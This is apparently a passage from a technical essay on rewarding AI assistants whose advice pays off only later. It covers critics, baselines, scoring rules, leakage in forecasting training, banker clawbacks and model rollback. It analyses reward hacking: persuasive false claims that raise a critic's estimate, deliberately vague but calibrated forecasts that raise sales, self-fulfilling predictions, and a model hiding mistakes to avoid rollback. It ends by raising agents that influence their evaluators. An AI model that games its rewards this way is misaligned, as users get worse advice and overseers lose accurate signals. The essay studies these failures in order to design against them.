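credit = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the sum equals the actual result minus the estimate from before the promise, so the inflated estimate cancels out and the average credit for the promise is 0. At λ = 0, the credit is the full 0.6. At λ = 0.95, it is 0.24 if the correction comes ten steps later, and almost 0.6 if it comes 100 steps later. In PPO training of a language model, each token is usually one step, so 100 steps may be a single paragraph. Setting λ to 1 removes this problem but brings back the noise and the wait for results.

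A critic may also learn to discount such promises. Its training compares its predictions with actual results, so after enough promises followed by 4K sets, it should give a lower estimate for the next one. But if results take months, the critic is learning from an older assistant's wording, and the current assistant may have found new claims that have not yet proved false in the critic's training data.

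A developer can protect a hindsight simulator by leaving the conversation out of its prompt, but a critic has to read the conversation to value what the assistant says. A developer could instead test the critic on pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the assistant makes a false claim. If the claim raises the critic's estimate but not the share of suitable purchases, the critic is rewarding persuasion. Zhang similarly treats a critic's output as a proxy until someone has checked it against what actually follows.

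### What would have happened without the advice

An accurate prediction of the result still doesn't show whether the advice helped. Suppose that without assistance a buyer would have chosen television C, which has a true utility of 1, but the assistant talks the buyer into the more expensive A, which has a true utility of 0.77. The score is still well above zero, so the harm is visible only in a comparison with what the buyer would have chosen alone.

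GRPO instead compares the assistant's answers with one another. If four answers lead to average utilities of −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, their mean is −0.35, so the last answer gets a credit of 0.15. Training correctly favours the least harmful answer, but a buyer who received no advice and bought nothing would have scored 0. The assistant can learn that staying silent is better only if silence, or something equivalent, is among the options it tries.

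Credit for advice is the average result with the advice minus the average result the same people would have had without it. If 70 out of 100 advised students find jobs and 65 would have found them without it, the advice accounts for five jobs. An assistant rewarded for all 70 could raise its score by attracting students who were likely to succeed without help.

In some artificial tasks, researchers can observe both results. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) rerun a search agent's attempt with one decision changed and the same random numbers afterwards. Compared with using fresh random numbers, this cut the share of decisions credited with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. The method works because the search engine and the grading program always respond the same way to the same input, but researchers cannot rerun a student's six months.

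With real users, a developer can withhold the advice from a random group, as Penda Health did when it gave only half of its clinicians the AI tool. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a rise in employment from 65% to 70% would take about 1,370 students in each group. This experiment would measure the average effect of the advice, not the effect of one conversation. To measure the effect of one part of the advice, such as a claim about salaries, the developer could leave out only that part for a random group. The comparison should include everyone who was offered the advice, because students who follow it may be more motivated than those who ignore it.

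Old records can't replace such an experiment unless they contain everything that influenced both the advice and the result. Zhang proves that without this information, even the sign of the credit can be impossible to determine. Suppose an assistant recommends a course to students who sound confident on the phone and advises the others against it, but the transcripts don't record their tone. Every student finds a job. Perhaps the confident students needed the course and the others would have found jobs either way, so recommending it to everyone would be better than recommending it to nobody. Or perhaps the confident students would have found jobs anyway and the course would have prevented the others from finding one, so recommending it to nobody would be better. The transcripts and results are identical in both cases.

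The developer also has to decide what "without the advice" means, because each baseline measures something different. An assistant that correctly reports C's resolution and recommends C may deserve a lot of credit compared with no help, but none compared with a plain table of the same specifications. The table is probably the better baseline for detecting persuasion, since both groups of buyers then have the same facts, and any difference in what they buy comes from how the assistant presented them.

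## Scoring rules for forecasts and advice

A developer can remove presentation from the score by asking the assistant for a probability. The assistant then reports, for example, a 30% chance that television B has 8K resolution instead of assuring the buyer that it does. When the television arrives, a formula scores the reported probability against the result. The formula is a proper scoring rule if forecasters get the highest average score by reporting what they believe.

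### The Brier score

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts:

loss = (p − y)²

Here p is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. The expected losses from an honest report and an exaggerated one are

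- reporting 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- reporting 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

More generally, a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a loss of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term measures how uncertain the event is and doesn't depend on the report. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between p and y, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, and so would do better by exaggerating. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is proper but penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1%, the logarithmic penalty is three times as large as after a forecast of 10%, while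 the Brier loss is only about a quarter larger.

An eloquent justification does not affect either score, because both depend only on the reported probability and the result. If 30% of sets like B have 8K, an assistant that reports 90% has an average loss of 0.57, however well it argues, compared with 0.21 for an honest 30%. But an assistant could attach a misleading explanation to an accurate probability without increasing its loss, and the buyer would still read it. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, add that a model can earn this kind of reward fairly easily without learning to reason properly.

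### Models trained on resolved events

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter language model. The training questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date, reasoned about them and gave a probability. The researchers began with 10,000 real questions and later added 100,000 that they generated automatically. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because it learned the answers to repeated questions.

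Standard GRPO made the model overconfident, even though the Brier score is proper, because it divides each attempt's score by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. The forecast of 1 scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so on average it scores worse by 0.01. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences equal in size, so the overconfident forecast gains in nine cases out of ten and loses the same amount in the tenth. Without safeguards, the model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. Leaving out the division cut that to 7.9%.

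The reward in this study could also include a bonus for the quality of the explanation, so eloquence could still raise it a little. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the probability, using the logarithmic score. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about news events. A separate model, the resolver, read later news and decided what had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster had no way to persuade it. Mistakes by the resolver added noise to the reward but did not favour any style of argument.

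*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scoring rules as rewards for the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives results from all three studies. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model and test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
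|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with Brier reward, 965 news questions | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.057 |

The question sets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Qwen3-32B improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, but its starting score was barely better than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. In the first study, the trained model scored better than OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) when seven of its forecasts were combined for each question, though Polymarket's prices scored better still (0.151).

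In the comparison of five scoring rules, the Brier reward gave the best Brier score, and the logarithmic reward gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043. In theory all five rules reward the same honest report, but with limited training they reinforced somewhat different behavior. Most of the differences in accuracy were small, and three of the rules had only one training run each. Answer length also varied widely. One rule produced answers of about 2,700 tokens and another about 360, and the longer answers had the worse Brier score (0.173 against 0.168).

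### How past events replace waiting

These models were trained on events whose outcomes were already public. The developer shows the model only the information available on an earlier date and scores its forecast immediately, so the model can train in a few days on thousands of events that took months to unfold.

This works only if the outcome stays hidden from the model. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents in a similar way, proves that its reward favours the best honest forecast if no information about outcomes leaks. If it does leak, training can instead reward the model for finding or remembering the answer.

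*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways the outcome of an event can leak to a model. The model may have read about the event in its training data, or a search tool may return pages written afterwards. *Future-as-Label* prevents the first kind of leak simply by asking only about events that were resolved after the model's training data ends, but this means each new model makes many old questions unusable.

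Search is harder to control. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each and found that leaks were pervasive, partly because websites update old pages. *ForecastGym* (2026) found similar faults in search services built for AI systems. The filter of one such service, Exa, let through undated results, which made up 61% of the total. With Exa's filtered results, Google's Gemini model achieved a Brier score of 0.080, far better than the betting market's score. With evidence collected before the events, the models did worse than the market.

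Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used Exa to collect their headlines. They used another model to look for headlines that revealed future events, and removed the affected questions from the test set. Their model scored much worse than the market, which suggests that any remaining leaks were limited.

Filtering search results for leaked answers can work well. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 results still contained a leak after filtering. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses date filters and a model that checks each result for leaks. It also sets cut-off dates on other data tools and blocks the web pages that announce the answers. *Hindcast* replaces live search with a fixed copy of Reddit, in which the model can read only posts written before the chosen date.

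Even a low leak rate can distort the scores, because leaks help most when the result was a surprise. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) treats a leak as moving the forecast part of the way towards the true result. If it moves the forecast halfway, the Brier loss falls by three quarters. For an event that happened, that reduces the loss from 0.64 to 0.16 if the leak-free forecast was 20%, but only from 0.01 to 0.0025 if it was 90%.

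The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a developer collects only resolved questions, and one asks whether an event will happen by the end of next year. The question can have resolved this early only if the event has happened, so the answer must be yes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions whose original deadline had passed.

Forecasts can be scored on past events, without waiting for new outcomes, because nothing a model writes today can change those events. The result of advice depends on what the user does after hearing it, so advice cannot be scored this way.

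### When the client sees only the chosen option

Suppose a client must choose between option A, which succeeds half of the time, and option B, which succeeds a tenth of the time. An adviser who knows these rates forecasts each option's probability of success. The client picks the option with the higher forecast, and the adviser receives a Brier score for that forecast.

| What the adviser reports | Client's choice | Adviser's expected loss | Client's chance of success |
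|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% | A | 0.25 | 50% |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 0.09 | 10% |

The adviser scores better by understating A's chance of success, because B's failure is easier to predict. The lie lowers the client's chance of success by 40 percentage points, and it is never tested because nobody tries A. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the lie. Over 1,000 clients, B would succeed about 100 times, as the adviser said, and the adviser's record would look excellent.

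An adviser can also benefit from giving bad advice when it wants to show off what it knows. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. Earlier forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. A new expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3, and earns money for improving on the earlier forecast for whichever option the company chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because it didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert believes is the worse option, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

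### Choosing at random and reweighting the score

Chen and colleagues' repair is to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide the score by that chance. Suppose the client takes the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest adviser then expects a loss of

0.95 × (0.25 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.34

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser's expected loss is the same as if the client had tried both options. Reporting 5% for A raises the expected loss on A from 0.25 to 0.45 and the total to 0.54, so the adviser no longer benefits from understating A's chances.

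The researchers compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and the rarely marked ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any.

The client must sometimes take an option that looks worse. In this example, the chance of success drops from 50% to 48%, which might be acceptable for television recommendations but not for surgery. Choosing at random less often reduces this loss but makes the scores noisier. If the less favoured option has a 5% chance of being chosen, the client multiplies its score by 20, and if it has a 0.1% chance, by 1,000, so a few unusual cases make up most of the adviser's total. Chen and colleagues proved that their guarantee requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, however small. The client must also keep the promise to choose at random even after hearing which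 option is better.

Oracle hindsight would avoid this harm, but it requires a simulator. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests having advisers forecast observable stand-ins for the consequences of each option. The client can then always choose the best option, if the stand-ins are reliable.

### Paying the adviser for the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, let the client always follow the recommendation, but give the adviser a stake in how it turns out. For an option that either succeeds or fails, a rescaled version of their simplest rule pays

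y − (p − y)²

where p is the forecast for the recommended option and y is 1 if it succeeds. This is a Brier penalty plus a bonus of 1 for success. An honest adviser who recommends an option with success probability q expects q − q(1 − q), or q². That is 0.25 for option A and 0.01 for option B, so the adviser recommends A. Exaggerating doesn't pay either, since reporting 90% for A lowers the expected payment from 0.25 to 0.09.

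Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such rules as selling the adviser shares in the client's project at rising prices. An adviser who owns shares wants the project to succeed, and the number of shares they buy shows what they think the project is worth. Companies use a similar idea when they pay managers partly in shares, and a developer could apply it to the person who approves an AI system's plans.

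This removes the random choices but limits what the client can learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a payment rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation itself and the recommended option's average value to the client. Suppose two treatments have the same average value, but one carries a small risk of death. A patient may want to know that risk, but paying the adviser to forecast it accurately would encourage the adviser to recommend treatments with predictable side effects over better ones.

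The adviser's pay also depends on luck, and an adviser who adds nothing useful still gets a share of any success. Under the rule above, an adviser earns 0.25 on average for recommending A even if the client would have chosen A anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting pay according to how much the adviser's information is worth in advance, so the client has to estimate that value.

Some advisers have a stake in the client's decision, such as a commission on sales. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows that ordinary scoring rules usually leave these advisers with a reason to misreport. The client can offset the adviser's interest with compensation, but can offset it exactly only if the client knows how much the adviser gains from each decision.

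Another possible fix is to make advisers compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that scoring several advisers against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss, can remove their incentive to influence the client's choice. If two equally informed advisers both report honestly, they tie whichever option the client picks, so neither gains by steering the client towards the predictable one. The solar example suggests that the incentive may be harder to remove when one adviser knows that another's forecast is wrong.

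### Forecasts that change the event

Even a forecaster who gives no advice can influence the result if people act on the forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, which makes one more likely. In the example, a published forecast of p leads to a run with probability

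f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p. The fixed points here are 10%, 60% and 90%. All three are honest forecasts, since each matches the probability of a run once the newspaper has published it.

The Brier score favors some of these forecasts over others. Its expected loss is 0.09 at 10% and at 90%, but 0.24 at 60%, because events with probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier to predict. The forecaster can lower the expected loss further by being slightly dishonest. Announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 94.6% and reduces the expected loss to 0.054, the lowest available. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore predict a run and help cause it, although a forecast of 10% would have been honest and the bank would probably have survived.

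Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. When there are only two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to bring it as close to honesty as the designer likes. But such a rule penalizes errors at some probabilities far more than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes adding audits that can detect manipulation, and finds a simple class of rules that deters it in a model with two outcomes.

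A different training method removes the incentive to influence events. The developer publishes a forecast, records what happens, and adjusts the next forecast to match, treating the results as unaffected by the forecast. In the bank example, this process settles on an honest forecast of 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and 90% if it is above. The training doesn't reward causing a run in either case, but the forecast may still cause one.

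Training on past events has a similar advantage, because a system can't earn reward by influencing an event that has already happened. The risk arises when a developer rewards a deployed system for forecasts that people have already acted on. Much personal advice is of this kind. A student who hears that they will probably fail a course may stop studying and fail, and the system then gets credit for accuracy.

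### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A client with no access to a scoring rule might check the adviser's record for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Foster and Hart (2023) give a simple case in which calibration is not good evidence of skill. If rain falls every second day, a forecaster who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, because the Brier score also measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

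Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved the stronger result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated over time even if an opponent controls it. The forecaster has to use some randomness, because otherwise the opponent could prevent calibration by sending rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and sunshine whenever it wasn't.

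In outline, one version of the method has the forecaster check its record for two neighbouring forecasts, such as 50% and 60%. Suppose rain has come too often after 50% forecasts and too rarely after 60% forecasts. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random. Rain would improve the record if the forecaster had picked 60% and worsen it if the forecaster had picked 50%, while a dry day would do the opposite. If the forecaster picks each with the right probability, the expected effects roughly cancel whether or not it rains, and the calibration error shrinks as the days add up. The method needs only past forecasts and results.

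Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to any test that accepts a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. For every such test, an ignorant forecaster has a strategy that is likely to pass, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, explain that tests without this weakness exist but must also use contingent predictions, meaning what the forecaster would predict if events took a particular course.

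A knowledgeable adviser can exploit calibration too, by withholding detail. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who gains from the client's decisions but has to stay calibrated to keep the client's trust. Jain and Perchet prove that the expert can merge different honest forecasts into vaguer ones, as long as the averages remain correct.

Suppose an assistant earns a commission on televisions. It knows that half of the sets it discusses have a 90% chance of supporting 8K and the other half have a 30% chance. Buyers need 8K, have no other suitable option and buy only if the stated chance is above 50%. The assistant could report each set's true chance, or it could say 60% for every set.

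| | Reports 90% or 30% | Always reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Yes | Yes |
| Sales per 100 buyers | 50 | 100 |
| Average true utility per buyer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The vague forecasts double the assistant's sales and halve the benefit to buyers, even though every average is accurate. The Brier score worsens to 0.24, but a developer who sees only that score can't tell whether the assistant is withholding information or the sets are just hard to predict. If a second forecaster scored 0.15 on the same sets, the developer would know that the assistant was withholding information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved in *Comparative testing of experts* that a simple test of this kind can always identify which of two experts is informed, although no test of a single record can do so reliably. Ye and colleagues similarly score each model against the betting market's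 price on the same date.

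## Deferred pay and clawbacks

Employers had to deal with delayed results long before AI developers did. A banker can receive a bonus for a loan years before the borrower defaults. At bonus time, a reckless loan may look better than a careful one because it earns more interest. A bonus paid in full at that point rewards the banker for how the loan looks, much as an immediate rating rewards an assistant for how its advice sounds.

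Firms have three ways to make pay depend on later results:

- **Deferral:** the firm awards the bonus now but pays part of it later, often in yearly instalments. An instalment vests when the employee becomes entitled to it.
- **Malus:** the firm reduces or cancels an instalment that has not yet vested.
- **Clawback:** the employee has to return money the firm has already paid.

Malus is easier to enforce than clawback because the firm still holds the money. An employee facing a clawback may have spent the money, paid tax on it or moved to another firm.

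### How long a firm should wait

Delaying pay for longer gives the firm better evidence of what the employee did, but employees value a distant payment less than the firm does, so the firm has to promise more. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) work out the best timing of pay given this tradeoff.

Suppose an employee can check deals carefully, at a personal cost of k, or carelessly at no cost. The firm can't observe the checking, so it pays a bonus if a deal is still sound after t years. The theory measures how informative that record is by

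I(t) = 1 − P(still sound | careless) / P(still sound | careful)

I is 0 when a sound deal reveals nothing about the checking, and approaches 1 when a careless employee would almost never have such a record. Being careless lowers the expected value of the bonus by the fraction I. The bonus must therefore be worth at least k/I to a careful employee. If the employee discounts the future by d per year more than the firm does, the firm's average cost is

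cost = k × e^(d × t) / I(t)

The cost is lowest when I is growing at exactly the rate d. Until then, the information gained by waiting another year outweighs the added cost of impatience, and after that it no longer does.

For example, suppose k is €10,000, d is 0.10, and deals fail at a constant rate of 0.05 per year if careful and 0.45 if careless. After one year, 95% of careful deals and 64% of careless ones are still sound.

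| Years until payment | Informativeness I | Average cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | €33,500 |
| 2 | 0.55 | €22,200 |
| 4 | 0.80 | €18,700 |
| 6 | 0.91 | €20,000 |
| 10 | 0.98 | €27,700 |

The best delay is about four years. The firm could learn more by waiting ten, but the extra information isn't worth the price.

This calculation assumes that the employee would accept the job for less than the bonus is worth. If the firm has to offer a bonus worth €20,000 to hire anyone, that bonus already supplies much of the incentive, so I needs to reach only 0.5, which takes about 1.7 years. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp show that in some such cases the firm should split the payment between two dates. An employee who dislikes risk should be paid on more dates, and should have to meet a higher standard of performance to earn the same payment at a later date.

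They also cite evidence that executives wait longer for their pay in firms that have more growth opportunities and spend more on research. This fits the theory if such firms learn little at first and a lot later, but other differences between the firms could also explain it.

Requiring firms to defer bonuses for longer won't necessarily make employees more careful. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) models an employee who both finds deals and checks them. The firm sees at once whether the employee has found a deal, but can judge the checking only gradually. Compulsory deferral can raise or lower the amount of checking, because it makes bonuses more expensive for the firm, which may then redesign the whole contract.

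### The rules in the United States, Europe and Britain

The American clawback rule, Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a listed company to recover excess incentive pay from its executives if it has to correct its accounts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) explains that the rule covers pay received in the three financial years before the company determines that it needs a correction. It applies to former executives too, and to some smaller corrections known as "little r" restatements. The company must recover the pay even if the executive was not at fault. For example, if an executive's bonus was 1% of a reported profit of $100 million and the true profit was $70 million, the company must recover $300,000.

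The SEC also bars companies from reimbursing executives for recovered pay, which would cancel the effect of the clawback. According to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation final rule adopted*, companies had to adopt recovery policies by 1 December 2023. In November 2026 the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed changing what companies disclose about clawbacks, but its list of rules to amend doesn't include Rule 10D-1. The proposal isn't final, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing disclosure rules still apply.

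This rule applies only when the accounts were wrong, so an executive who makes a disastrous acquisition and reports it accurately has nothing to return.

European bank rules rely more on deferral. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive makes banks defer at least 40% of the variable pay of staff who can expose them to serious risk, and at least 60% of particularly large awards. Mercer's *EU financial regulator updates sound remuneration guidelines* gives the minimum deferral period as four to five years, up from three to five. The rules may change again, since the European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) announced a review of pay rules for these staff.

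Britain shortened its deferral periods in October 2025. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) says that senior bankers now wait four years for their full bonus instead of eight, and that the most senior can receive the first part after one year instead of three. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, requires them to defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that (*Remuneration Reform*, 2025). For a £1 million bonus, they must defer £468,000, compared with £600,000 under the old rules.

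One respondent to the PRA's consultation wanted a three-year minimum, arguing that most bad outcomes appear by then. The PRA's analysis found that firms discovered 70% of bad outcomes within four years of the decision but fewer than half within three. The share discovered therefore grew by at least two fifths in the fourth year. This share differs from I in the theory because it doesn't compare careful and careless bankers, but such fast growth is a good reason to wait the extra year.

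But paying in instalments weakens the protection. If the £468,000 vests in four equal parts and a problem appears halfway through the fourth year, the bank can cancel only the last £117,000. To recover the rest, it would have to use a clawback or cut the banker's other bonuses, which the PRA allows. A banker who receives £1 million every year has about £1.17 million unvested just after each award, so the bank can usually cut more than the bonus for the bad deal. The PRA also expects banks to stop all vesting while they investigate someone, but it accepts that some problems will still emerge too late.

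### How firms and executives responded

Evidence suggests that people often respond to such rules by moving pay or misconduct to where the rules don't apply. Lilian Chan and colleagues studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks, and reported in *The Accounting Review* in 2015 that managers did less to manipulate the accounts directly but more to raise short-term profit by other means, such as cutting research spending. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. Cutting research is a real business decision, so it doesn't lead to a correction of the accounts or trigger a clawback. Companies that choose to adopt clawbacks may differ from others, which makes it harder to predict the effect of a compulsory rule.

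Since 2014, EU law has limited a banker's bonus to the size of their fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that banks made up for this limit by raising executives' fixed pay, and found no reduction in the risks banks took. Fixed pay doesn't depend on results, so the limit left less pay that a bank could defer or cancel.

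The PRA expects its 2025 changes to work in the opposite direction. If deferral is less burdensome, banks may replace some fixed pay with bonuses, so more of a banker's income would depend on later results. The effect on pay is not yet known. The European Commission lists "unintended effects on pay structures" among the problems its review will address.

A similar shift could happen in AI training. If delayed scores apply only to product recommendations, an assistant may learn to put the same sales message into general explanations, which are rated immediately.

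### When losses cost the agent nothing

Waiting to pay an agent doesn't help if the worst result leaves the agent no worse off than doing nothing. Consider a gamble with a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 50. Its average value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35. An agent that keeps the gains but bears none of the losses expects 0.1 × 100 = +10, so it prefers the gamble to doing nothing.

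Deferring pay does not remove this incentive to gamble. The firm waits, sees the loss and pays nothing, but an agent who had refused to gamble would have received nothing either. A clawback can recover only what the firm has paid, and after a loss it has paid nothing. Both tools help when an early success hides a loss, but here the problem is that pay cannot fall below zero. *Only Time Will Tell* models the same limit on pay, but its employee chooses whether to be careful, not which gamble to take.

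The agent must have something else to lose. A stake of just over 11 is enough to deter this gamble, because the expected loss of 0.9 × 11.1, about 10, offsets the expected gain. But a stake smaller than the full loss still leaves some harmful gambles attractive. With a stake of 20, an agent offered a 20% chance of the same gain expects 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = +4, even though the gamble loses 20 on average. Unvested bonuses from earlier years can serve as a stake for an established banker, but a newly hired one may have none.

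Trained models don't need such savings, because a developer can give them a negative reward. The floor returns if the reward counts successes and ignores failures, as when a company adds up thumbs-up ratings or discards failed attempts. Suppose a model can choose between the gamble and a safe action worth 5. If the reward treats every loss as 0, the gamble averages 10 and training favours it. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, doesn't help, because it lowers both scores equally. The reward has to include the full loss of 50.

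### Paying for public goods after they prove useful

Retroactive funding applies payment for results to public goods such as free software. A funder waits to see which projects helped people, then rewards those projects. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has supported the idea, arguing that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful.

Most projects need money before they have results. In an impact market, investors pay for the work at the start in return for a share of any reward a funder later pays. They profit if they are good at predicting which projects the funder will value, so the funder doesn't have to make those predictions itself.

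Investors in such a market have the same limit on their losses. If a project turns out to be harmful, their share becomes worthless, but they don't pay for the harm. The gamble above would attract investors whenever a tenth of the reward for a gain of 100 exceeded the cost of the work. Owen Cotton-Barratt and others have criticised impact markets for this reason, since they could finance projects that everyone expects to do more harm than good. Charitable funders can make bad grants too, but a funder that considers the possible harm in advance has no reason to back this gamble.

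One proposed remedy is for funders to pay no more than a project's expected value when it began. The gamble's expected value was −35, so it would earn nothing even if it succeeded. But the funder has to estimate the original odds after seeing the result, and hindsight bias could distort that estimate. The gamble has a positive expected value if its chance of success is above one third, so a funder who sees it succeed and decides that the chance must have been 40% would value it at +10 and reward it.

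The remedy also depends on every large funder following it, because investors need only one future buyer who pays for successes without asking about the risks. Requiring investors to deposit money against possible harm would directly address the floor on their losses, but it would exclude people with good projects and little capital, and someone would still have to measure the harm.

### What a developer can take back from a model

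A bank can cancel an unpaid bonus without changing anything else. Once training has used a reward, a developer can't reclaim it this way, because the reward has already changed the model's parameters and later training has built on that change.

Giving an equal penalty afterwards doesn't exactly reverse the change. Suppose a model chooses between a false answer and an honest one, and θ is the logarithm of the odds that it chooses the false one. In a simple form of reinforcement learning with a step size of 1, a reward of R for the false answer changes θ by

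R × (1 − π)

where π is the current probability of the false answer. If π starts at 50%, a reward of 1 raises θ from 0 to 0.5 and π to 62%. A later penalty of 1 lowers θ by only 0.38, which leaves π at 53%. If other training has meanwhile raised π to 95%, the penalty lowers θ by just 0.05. Repeated penalties can still remove the behaviour, but the developer has to keep training until tests show that it has gone.

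The closest equivalent to deferral and malus is to withhold the reward until after an audit. The developer stores each conversation, waits for the outcome and trains on the conversation only if it passes the audit. A television shop, for example, could hold back its training data until it had checked the delivered sets against the assistant's claims. The drawbacks are the delay described earlier and the cost of the checks.

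Developers could also copy the banks and give part of the reward early, but the early part may be enough to teach the wrong behaviour. In the earlier example, the dishonest assistant's buyers expected 0.8 and received −0.4 on average, while the honest assistant's buyers expected and received 0.3. If 60% of the reward came from the first rating and 40% from the actual result, the dishonest assistant would receive 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32, slightly more than the honest one. The honest assistant would receive more only if the first rating counted for less than about 58% of the reward.

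When a problem emerges after training, a developer can correct the scores in the stored data and retrain from a version of the model saved before the bad data was used. This comes closer to a true clawback than a penalty does, because the mistaken reward never affects the new model. The developer needs records of which conversations were used to train each version, and must repeat all the training since the saved one. Retraining the current model on the corrected data takes less computation but does not fix the problem shown by the equation.

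The fastest option is to restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Doing so discards any useful improvements made since. The developer also has to remove the faulty reward, or the next round of training may produce the same behaviour. None of these methods helps users who have already acted on bad advice.

The largest difference from banking is in deterrence. A clawback can influence a banker who never faces one, because the banker knows the rule and expects to need the money. A model has no salary or savings to lose, and ordinary training changes its behaviour through the rewards it receives, whether or not it anticipates a penalty. A warning that the developer may restore an earlier version would deter only a system that understood it and preferred to keep its current parameters, and such a system would also have a reason to hide its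 mistakes.

Deferred pay can still influence the managers who decide when to release a model. A company could hold back part of their bonuses until it knew how users had fared, and cut the bonuses of managers who had ignored warnings. The model's training would still need a reward that accounts for harm to users.

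## How an agent can shape the later evaluator or the recorded outcome

A reward that accounts for harm to users works only if someone notices the harm and a record of it reaches the developer. An AI system that acts in the world may be able to influence both that person and the record.

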